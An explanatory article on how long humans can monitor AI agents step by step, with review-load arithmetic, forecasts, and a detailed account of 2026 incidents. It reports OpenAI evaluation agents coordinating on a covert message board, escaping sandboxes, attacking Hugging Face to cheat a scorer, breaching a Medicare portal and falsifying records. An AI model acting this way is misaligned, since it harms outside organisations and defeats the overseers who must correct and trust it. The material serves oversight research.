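# How long AI agents will work at a pace humans can monitor

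## What is being timed, and when human monitoring fails

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that works towards a goal in repeated steps, using tools to do things such as run code or send messages. Most agents run on a language model, a program that reads and writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model writes an instruction, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle is one step, which may be as small as opening a file or as large as making a payment.

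A person could follow the first agents' work step by step. Agents have since become faster and more numerous, and they run for longer, which makes their work harder to follow. The monitorable interval begins when agents do useful work at a pace people can follow, and ends when people can no longer monitor that work step by step. Some observers think the interval is already over for the most advanced work, others expect it to last months or years, and others deny that it has any fixed length, because people can change how they supervise agents and choose how fast agents run.

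Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that somebody has to judge an agent's work while it is under way, because reviewing outputs alone misses errors and testers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent. They define human oversight as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), the research institute Data & Society calls the gap between what a user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Agents act quickly and across many systems at once, so a small mistake in that gap can spread.

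### Human pace and machine pace

Human pace is a rate of work at which one competent person can read, understand and stop each step before the next one matters. The definition includes stopping because reading alone changes nothing. When an agent takes an irreversible action and only then asks for approval, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control". Human pace also depends on the job, because some steps matter more than others. An agent that opens fifty files in a second may still be working at human pace if opening them has no consequences, but an agent that deletes a database in that second is not.

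Machine pace is a rate or volume of work that no available group of people can read, understand and stop. The monitorable interval therefore includes the period when one person cannot keep up but a team could. It has no single closing date, because the number of available people varies. A company with two reviewers reaches machine pace sooner than a company with two hundred, even if both run identical agents.

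An agent that stops and waits for approval can't get ahead of its reviewer. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that effective oversight can undermine the main selling point of agents, which is that they operate on their own. Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, even though the agent still waits for them.

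### Machine speed from Wiener to Bostrom

The worry that machines will act too fast for people to monitor predates language models. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) was willing to grant that people can eventually understand any machine they build. He worried that they may understand it only long after it has finished its task, when criticism is useless, just as a driver may see a wall and brake only after the car has hit it. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its operators, as long as it acts faster than they do.

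Wiener also saw that an off switch is not enough if the operator lacks timely information about the machine. He compared such an operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. The same problem can arise over months as well as split seconds. In his example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can bankrupt an owner who learns six months late that he should have stopped production. The outcome depends on how fast consequences accumulate compared with how fast people learn of them. Wiener wrote of man and machine operating on "two distinct time scales" that are hard to coordinate.

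Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, considered an extreme speed gap in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). To argue that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. At that ratio, one year for the prisoner lasts about half a minute for the masters. Vinge argued that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely devise advice that would lead to release. He called such a mind weakly superhuman because it is a human-level mind running at a higher clock speed. He distinguished this from strong superhumanity, suggesting that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years would probably not arrive at any human insight, so speed and depth are separate advantages.

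The philosopher Nick Bostrom later drew similar distinctions in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. At 10,000 times human speed, such a system could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A person would need about five working years to retrace one hour of its thinking. Bostrom distinguished this from collective superintelligence, which combines a large number of smaller intellects, and from quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

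The computer scientist Yorick Wilks questioned whether speed belongs on the list. He argued that enough parallel hardware can always raise raw speed, which makes it hard to connect speed itself with any advance in intelligence, and in *Danger Ahead With AI* (2019) he put more weight on memory and retrieval. Even if he is right about intelligence, the dispute hardly matters for monitoring, since a reviewer who falls behind a fast machine is no better off if the machine is unintelligent. Monitoring can also fail before agents are faster than people by the orders of magnitude Bostrom describes. Today's agents are typically only several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and a reviewer can lose track of their work at that ratio too.

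### How agents outrun a monitor

Serial speed is how fast a single agent works compared with a person on the same task. It sets the time a reviewer has before the next step. Finishing a task sooner doesn't always shorten that time, however. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents finish sooner in large part because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one attempt where a person would go back and forth, and they look fewer things up. An agent that finishes in a fifth of the time with a fifth of the steps takes the same number of steps per hour as the person.

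Parallel copies are agents running at the same time. Each can work at human pace even when the group as a whole works faster. *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, notes that a person sped up ten times would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one. But copies working on unrelated jobs are easier to review than one very fast agent. Ten such copies can each have a reviewer, while ten reviewers cannot easily divide up the fast agent's work, because each step makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. Monitoring copies is therefore at first a matter of having enough reviewers. It becomes harder once the agents depend on one another, since (as Mitchell and colleagues note) a failure can arise when one agent does not pass on information that another needs. A reviewer assigned to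 either agent alone might see nothing wrong.

Run length is the clock time an agent works before it stops or a person steps in. A longer run creates more history to review, though not necessarily more steps per hour. Someone checking step 900 may need to know what happened at step 40, and a run that lasts through the night needs a second shift of reviewers. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built for long tasks, treats the oversight of unattended runs as a separate problem and finds no general, tested theory of how agents go wrong over long stretches. One pattern it lists is a burst of warning signs before a failure. If this is typical, a reviewer who checks at fixed intervals could easily miss the signs.

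Slowing an agent down does not help when its work is too hard for people to understand at any speed. Vinge's strong superhumanity and Bostrom's quality superintelligence are the extreme cases, but more ordinary causes can have the same effect. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that coordinate can drift from natural language into more efficient formats that people cannot read without special tools. This can happen without any intent to hide anything, and people can lose oversight gradually without noticing.

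### Review load

A simple piece of accounting puts these routes on one scale. Review load, L, is the hours of human checking that agents' work demands in each hour:

L = N × r × q × t

Here N is the number of agents, r the steps each agent takes per hour, q the share of steps that people check, and t the hours each check takes. H is the number of reviewer-hours available per hour, which equals the number of reviewers on duty if they never pause. Monitoring fails when L is greater than H.

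If an agent takes 60 steps an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking fills 30 minutes of every hour, so L is 0.5. Two agents would take all of the reviewer's time. With three, L would be 1.5 while H is 1, and the reviewer would fall another half hour behind every hour.

Parallel copies raise N, and serial speed raises r when it means more steps per hour. Long histories and difficult material raise t, and material that nobody can understand makes t unlimited, so no staff could keep up with even one agent. The remaining term, q, is the easiest to cut. If the reviewer in the example checks one step in ten, they can handle twenty agents instead of two, but nine steps in ten go unseen. This is sampling rather than step-by-step monitoring, and whether it is good enough depends on who or what chooses the steps to check. One candidate is an AI monitor, a model that reads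 another model's actions or reasoning and flags what a person should see.

Keeping L below H is necessary for step-by-step monitoring, but not sufficient. If a single agent makes 1,200 steps an hour, one every three seconds, and each check again takes 30 seconds, L is 10, so ten reviewers working in rotation can cover every step. But each verdict arrives 30 seconds after the step, by which time the agent has taken ten more, so nobody can stop anything in time. When the agent does not wait for verdicts, t must also be shorter than the gap before the next step that matters.

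Timely monitoring also breaks down somewhat before L reaches H, because steps that need checking arrive unevenly. If arrivals are random and check times vary randomly around their mean, t, the standard queueing result for a single reviewer is an average time from arrival to verdict of t divided by (1 − L/H). With checks averaging 30 seconds, that is one minute when the reviewer is busy half the time and five minutes when the reviewer is busy nine-tenths of the time. H also depends on reviewers' skills as well as their number, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation erodes those skills.

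### The time left

Suppose that L doubles every d months and H stays where it is. After T months the load has grown by a factor of 2 to the power T/d. Setting the enlarged load equal to H and solving for T gives the time left:

T = d × log2(H/L)

If reviewers have eight times the capacity they currently need, H/L is 8, and the load can double three times before it reaches that capacity. That takes 12 months if the doubling time d is 4 months, and 36 months if d is 12 months.

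| Spare capacity now (H/L) | Doublings left | Time left if d = 4 months | Time left if d = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 months | 12 months |
| 8 | 3 | 12 months | 36 months |
| 64 | 6 | 24 months | 72 months |

An organisation that doubles its review staff delays the closing date by exactly one doubling time, d, which is only four months in the fast case. An estimate of N, r, q or t that is wrong by a factor of two also moves the date by only one d, whereas an error in d lengthens or shortens the whole interval in proportion. Most of the disagreement about the interval's length should therefore come from different estimates of the growth rate.

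The calculation also works when H grows. If reviewing capacity doubles every 12 months while load doubles every 4, the ratio of load to capacity doubles every 6 months, and a cushion of 8 lasts 18 months instead of 12. If capacity grows as fast as load, the gap never closes. If L is already larger than H, the logarithm is negative and T gives the time since monitoring failed. This all assumes steady exponential growth, which a sudden change in t would break. For example, agents that switched to an unreadable format would use up the remaining doublings in a day.

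### Why a time horizon is a different quantity

The best-known doubling time for AI agents is that of METR's time horizon, and it is not a suitable value for d. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They paid skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, recorded how long the successful attempts took, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve for each agent that gives its chance of success as σ(β(log h − log m)), where m is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon, β sets the steepness, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When m equals h, the difference in logs is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time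 horizon.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. Suppose an agent with that horizon works five times faster than a person. On tasks that take a skilled person two hours, it will succeed about half the time, finishing in 24 minutes when it does. If its owner queues up thirty such tasks, the agent may run for twelve hours, but its horizon is still two hours. Similarly, METR notes that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because many workers could split them. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks on which the agent's reliability varies. In METR's illustration, an agent with a horizon a little over two hours always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

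Review load therefore need not double when time horizons do. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days for models released from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, and thought the trend might have sped up since 2024. They attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. None of those is a count of steps or agents. A firm whose agents move from two-hour tasks to four-hour tasks may see no change in steps per hour, and so no change in L. L may even fall if managers trust the more reliable agents and check less. It may also rise tenfold while the horizon stays the same, because the firm bought ten times as many copies. Longer horizons give people a reason to delegate more, so the two quantities probably rise together, but the definition doesn't fix the ratio between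 them.

### What forecasters have put dates on

Published forecasts mostly date AI capabilities, which are only one part of the problem. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but cautioned that the trend could change and that their tasks may not represent real work. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasts that month-long autonomous plans will reach 50% reliability in about January 2029, which falls inside that range. The post comes closer to addressing monitoring than most because it identifies human verification, rather than computing power, as the main cost of complex tasks, but it does not estimate when people will run out of hours to verify agents' work.

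Forecasts of this kind can become outdated quickly. A METR staff member made predictions about software engineering on 14 January 2026. A month later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she judged them much too conservative.

*Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the research group EleutherAI, treats the survival of oversight as a race. More advanced AI is better at evading monitors and also better at building them, and people depend on AI assistance to keep up. If they fall behind, they lose that assistance and fall further behind. On this account, the period in which humans can monitor AI agents could end abruptly at a tipping point, and a smooth doubling formula would give little warning.

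The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* comes closest to addressing the question directly. It summarises a study based on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities. The study concludes that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems, but that their foundations are likely to erode and newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate. It identifies more than twenty ways this could happen, but the summary gives no dates for them. The study covers automated checks and probes of a model's internal computations as well as human monitoring of steps. The experts disagreed about whether models will come to reason in internal states instead of in text that people can read, which would directly affect how long humans can monitor agents. According to the institute, developers do not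 routinely track many of the properties on which oversight depends, so some of the erosion could go unnoticed.

The length of the interval therefore has to be inferred, and a date for task length is not enough to determine it. Suppose agents do become able to complete month-long tasks in January 2029. One firm runs a single agent on such a task, at 60 steps an hour with 30-second checks and a reviewer always on duty. Its load is 0.5 against a capacity of 1, so it is still inside the interval. Another firm runs 200 of the same agents with ten reviewers on duty, so its load is 100 against a capacity of 10. If that load had been doubling every four months, the firm left the interval about 13 months earlier, around the end of 2027.

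## The view that the interval is already over for the most advanced work

Some observers think that people can no longer follow the most capable agents, at least where developers run them in large numbers. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, the management scholar Tom Davenport (2026) thinks people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents, and that no person or group could follow everything a larger number do. Leading developers run far more than that. Davenport mentions a swarm of about 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. OpenAI said afterwards that it could not rule out that the agents had accessed the data of a human researcher who was close to solving the problem. An outside reviewer has little chance of establishing what the agents read if the company that ran them cannot.

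Davenport gives no measurement to support the number ten. The investor Tunguz writes that he can barely manage four agents, because they keep asking for clarification or permission and he loses track of which one is doing what. He blames poor tools. The software developer Danjou calculates the number by dividing the time an agent stays useful without attention by the time each check takes. If agents can work for 30 minutes between checks and a check takes three minutes, one person can look after about ten. If a check takes ten minutes, the number falls to three. Ten is therefore plausible for some jobs, but the number will change with the agents and the tools.

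Davenport's more important claim is that adding people does not help. This is most plausible when agents influence one another, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, while 1,200 form 719,400, so someone who watches only a few of the 1,200 agents sees very little of what could affect their work.

The speed and opacity of agents make them even harder to monitor. Shimabukuro (2026) quotes Davenport as saying that agents now work so much faster than people that human review, where it happens at all, is "very cursory". An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security site, makes the related argument that agents can adapt and coordinate at machine speed while human institutions investigate only afterward. Both Davenport and the essay rely on the same example, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face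 in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It did not intend the agents to communicate, but they all had access to a server that supplied software packages, and they used it as a message board.

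Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 used the message board. Those agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. (Davenport mistakenly gives 1,200 as the number of agents that OpenAI was testing.) Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could cheat it.

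OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day in August. The table below combines its chronology with the findings of the independent investigation and Hugging Face's account.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | Who noticed what |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the server, and some reached the internet without permission | Around 26 May an OpenAI team observed both |
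| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to the run and its message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity made the server unavailable | On 5 July responders found the administrator-level compromise and took the server offline. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
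| 8–10 July | Agents set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | No detection reported |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
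| 19–21 July | Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems | An alert on 19 July started an investigation. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and disclosed this on 21 July |

OpenAI discovered partly by luck that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. During its internal investigation, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to the software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because an attacker had used them.

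Agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July (UTC). In under 13 hours they had administrator access across several clusters of the company's machines, so a security team that checked its logs once a day could have missed the whole escalation. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, and over 90% of them quickly joined it.

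Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that the company needed AI to keep up with. Language models sorting its security alerts first revealed the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. People could evidently have read that log themselves, but only after the attack was over.

### How much of it people could have read

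*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction by Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) reports 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day, or one every 11 seconds. If a reviewer could judge each action in 30 seconds, three people on duty could have kept up on average. Unfamiliar attack code probably takes longer to judge, and at five minutes per action, keeping up would have required about 27 reviewers. A large company could still find that many, but the agents would have taken about 27 more actions before each review was finished.

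The message board was also small enough for a team to read. It received 70,000 messages and files, an average of roughly 550 an hour, which five people could have covered by spending 30 seconds on each. Understanding them would have been harder, because agents wrote many of their messages as long strings of capitalised abbreviations, and Wijk and colleagues found the entries difficult to interpret without extensive context.

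The full transcripts, which contain each agent's reasoning as well as its actions, were far too long for one person to read as they appeared. The investigators received about 1,300 of them, and many ran to several million tokens. If each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and 65,000 hours for all 1,300. To read them as they appeared over six days, OpenAI would have needed about 450 people reading around the clock. Those transcripts came almost entirely from agents that used the message board. Tens of thousands of other agents were running, and nobody knew in advance which ones would matter.

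A small team could therefore have followed the attack if someone had pointed it out, but no team of realistic size could have found it by reading everything.

The investigation is perhaps the best evidence for the view that people can no longer follow such work. Three specialists spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the attack was over. They used about $400,000 worth of AI processing and still had to delegate most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of them missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators could not check everything and could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled them. They also found at least 96 transcripts in which the agents under investigation had falsified parts of the record,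 although every case they saw was a small test.

This evidence shows only that three people could not reconstruct the behaviour of 1,200 agents in six days. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' mistakes. A larger team with several months might do much better, but its reconstruction would come too late to stop an agent.

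### Discovery delays in other cases

Several other cases came to light in 2026 long after the agents had acted. The delay between an action and its discovery is relevant to whether people can follow agents. The further delay before disclosure mostly depends on what a company decides to do with what it knows. The table lists the two delays separately.

| Case | Agents acted | Developer discovered it | Delay before discovery | Disclosure |
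|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first message board | From 12 May | Around 26 May | About 2 weeks | August |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days | By Hugging Face on 16 July, by OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Up to 55 days | To the Australian agency on 10 September, to the public in late September |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | By 30 July | At most about 4 months | 30 July |

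Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI had documented the case internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It took another 29 days to email the government agency responsible. The agency's security team read the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records and that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

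Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported that month. The company may have known earlier, so the disclosure date gives only an upper limit on how long it took to notice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

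The delay in the Medicare case partly reflects when OpenAI started looking. It began its review because of the Hugging Face attack, and without that attack it might have found the Medicare breach much later or not at all. The table also omits cases that nobody has discovered yet, so typical delays could be longer than these figures suggest.

### Whether speed caused the delays

The chronology at OpenAI also supports a less dramatic explanation, in which people had days or weeks to act but misjudged what they saw. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in monitoring and governance, and the warning signs that OpenAI missed. One of its teams saw the first message board more than six weeks before the attack. After an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, on-call staff correctly identified the message board and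 then let the run continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over the server, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Another cause was that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding and paid less attention to research workloads such as this evaluation, although it already used AI monitors to read models' chains of thought. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and the independent investigation did not assess how effective the safeguards were. If the claim is right, OpenAI could have caught the agents despite their speed, but it had left them largely unwatched.

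SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws a similar lesson for security teams. The attacker's speed and autonomy were new, but its techniques were familiar. The remedies are familiar too, such as isolating the systems that execute code and monitoring machine credentials.

The agents' speed probably explains much of the damage at Hugging Face but little of the delay at OpenAI. If they had worked at a tenth of the pace, the 13 hours from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access would have become about five and a half days. Hugging Face cut the agents off after about two days, so it would probably have stopped the attack long before they gained administrator access. OpenAI took nine days from that first command to connect its agents to the attack, so it would still have been too late. This assumes that detection would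 have taken the same time, which is uncertain because slower agents generate fewer suspicious events per hour.

The Medicare case is an even weaker example of an agent working too fast to monitor. It involved a single agent, and a person reading its transcript that morning would probably have noticed that it had broken into something. But OpenAI had billions of other runs, and even a slow agent can go unnoticed among that many if nobody has a way to pick it out. Spending one minute on each of a billion runs would take about 17 million hours, which is a year of full-time work for more than 8,000 people.

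Those who think the interval is over can accept most of this and still point out that OpenAI now relies on AI monitors to select which of the agents' actions people see. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. At their 11 July rate, the agents would take about 160 actions in that time. A person who responds to a notification may well prevent serious harm, but is no longer following the work step by step.

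This defence succeeds, but it does not show that the interval ended in July 2026, when the incident made the loss of step-by-step monitoring visible. OpenAI had no team reading every step of these evaluations in June either, and well before the attack its training runs must have produced more than people could read.

### Whether evaluation swarms represent ordinary use

The Hugging Face attack took place under unusual conditions. OpenAI had told the agents to hack and had removed safeguards that its customers' agents normally have. About 95% of the agents ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than any product allows. Many of the test's 898 tasks may have no solution. There were 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

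In a follow-up experiment, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and software that surround its models in production, and found that this could reduce their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also tested a feature that has a second model review risky actions before they happen. The feature would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers, but they give some reason to expect that ordinary agents misbehave less often and are easier to catch when they do.

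But some of the triggers, such as broken links and missing files, are common in everyday work. In May, before any of the ExploitGym runs, an agent tried to compromise the package server because a spreadsheet task contained links it could not open. A few days later, another agent left the first note on the server because it needed a missing protein file. Neither agent had a hacking task, nor did the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. However, these agents also ran inside OpenAI without the protections of a public product.

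The number of agents is a bigger difference. Someone like Tunguz, who runs four agents and answers their questions, can still read much of what they do, even if he finds it tiring. The documented failures come from developers' own training and testing, where thousands of agents run at once and people never read most of their output. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project suggests that swarms of this size are already moving from tests into research, but OpenAI is a leading developer with unusual resources, so the project is weak evidence of how many agents an ordinary company runs.

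## The view that the interval lasts months

People who can follow their agents' work today may soon be unable to. The most explicit forecast of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from April 2025. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. The scenario describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that leads the field and uses its agents mainly to speed up its own AI research. In January 2027 each OpenBrain researcher manages a team of agents, and by September the staff can barely follow what the agents are doing.

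That takes eight months, but the authors are very uncertain. They think events in 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times faster or slower, so the eight months could be anything from seven weeks to more than three years. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, and that their median dates were somewhat later. *When Decades Become Days*, an outside critique by Second Thoughts, nevertheless calls the scenario the most extensive explanation yet of how transformative AI could arise.

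### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

A company with a fixed stock of chips can run many copies of a model slowly or a few copies fast. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) works out both extremes for 1,000 chips of a type he expects to exist in 2027.

To produce a token, a chip has to read the whole model from its memory. It also has to read a cache for each copy, which holds the copy's working notes on the text so far. One pass through all this gives every copy one token, so the speed of each copy in tokens per second is

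s = k × B / (W + n × C)

Here k is the number of chips that share one model, B is the number of terabytes (TB) each chip can read per second, W is the size of the model, n is the number of copies the group serves, and C is the size of each copy's cache. Dean assumes that B is 720 TB per second and W is 5 TB. His other assumptions imply that C is about 0.025 TB.

To run as many copies as possible, he puts a whole model on each chip and fills the remaining 11 TB of usable memory with caches, which is enough for 440 copies per chip, or 440,000 in total. Each pass reads 16 TB, so at 720 TB a second each copy produces 45 tokens a second.

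To make each copy run as fast as he thinks reasonable, he spreads each model over ten chips and uses it to serve only ten copies. The ten chips read 7,200 TB a second and need only about 5.3 TB per pass, so each copy produces 1,350 tokens a second. But 1,000 chips make only 100 such groups, so the company can run just 1,000 copies.

Dean expects a leading company to settle between these extremes. For the first quarter of 2027, he projects 4,000 chips running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, which matches the formula if four chips share each model. By the fourth quarter, he projects 600,000 copies of a smaller model running at 430 tokens a second on more chips.

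The table below converts tokens to words at about three words for every four tokens. It compares the result with the scenario's benchmark for human thought, about 10 words a second.

| Setting | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Words per second, each | Multiple of human thought | Words per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips, most copies | 440,000 | 45 | 34 | 3.4 | 15 million |
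| 1,000 chips, fastest copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1,010 | 100 | 1 million |
| First quarter of 2027 | 300,000 | 230 | 170 | 17 | 52 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 600,000 | 430 | 320 | 32 | 190 million |
| End of 2027, from Dean's summary | 1 million | 670 | 500 | 50 | 500 million |

The last two rows describe roughly the same moment but are inconsistent. Dean's summary gives 1 million copies at 50 times human speed, more than twice the output in his quarterly table. He attributes the higher figure to efficiency gains late in the year, but the table already assumes a much smaller model by then.

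Even the slowest setting is more than three times as fast as human thought. It would take about 3.6 million people, each reading 250 words a minute, to read everything the 440,000 slow copies produce. Switching to the 1,000 fast copies would reduce the number of readers needed to about 240,000, but each copy would think a hundred times faster than the person trying to stop it.

### Why competence ends the interval

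Faster chips cannot explain why the interval ends in this model, because agents were already faster than human thought before 2027. Dean assumes models produced about 100 tokens a second in 2024, more than seven times the benchmark. He estimates that an AI company's employees each used only about 16 minutes of that output a day. By early 2027 his agents are little more than twice as fast as the 2024 models, but they work around the clock.

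In early 2026, OpenBrain's best model, Agent-1, is like a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. OpenBrain can leave its later models alone, so making them wait for people would only waste expensive chips.

Volume grows fairly modestly by comparison during 2027. Total output less than quadruples between the first and fourth quarters, with a doubling time of nearly five months. If checking each step took as long as before, a company with four times the reviewing capacity it needed in the first quarter could just about keep up for the rest of the year. OpenBrain's staff lose track sooner because the work also becomes harder to check.

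### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explain why OpenBrain might need only about a year to get from automated coding to superintelligence. They start from a superhuman coder. By their definition, a company has one when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. This speedup measures how fast the agents finish tasks, not how fast they write or think.

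They estimate that such agents would speed up coding about a hundredfold, because the agents would be faster and more numerous than human coders, and each would be as good as the best human coder. Research as a whole would speed up only about fivefold, because people would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

For each later milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI help or more computing power, then shorten that time to account for the expected speed-up from AI. They think people would typically need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, a system as good as the best human at the whole job. They expect the speed-up to rise from 5-fold to 25-fold during this step, which shortens the four years to about four months. They also give a 15% chance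 that the first superhuman coder will already have the missing skills, in which case this step takes no time.

| Milestone | Human time to the next milestone | Research speed-up | Median date | 80% interval | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years, or none (15% chance) | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
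| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | | 2,000 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

Superintelligence arrives in the scenario four months before its authors' median forecast. They give at least a 10% chance that it would not arrive this century, even if a superhuman coder existed in March 2027. Few of these numbers rest on data, and the authors concede in a December 2025 note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

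### What OpenBrain's staff can still follow

| Date | Agents | What the staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Manage the agent closely and correct it |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Each researcher manages a team of agents |
| March and April 2027 | Agent-3, 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed | Read a small minority of the output. Double-checking a day's work takes several days |
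| June 2027 | Agent-3, 250,000 copies | The best researchers still contribute ideas, but spend most of their time trying to keep up |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed | Barely follow, much as a board of directors follows its company |

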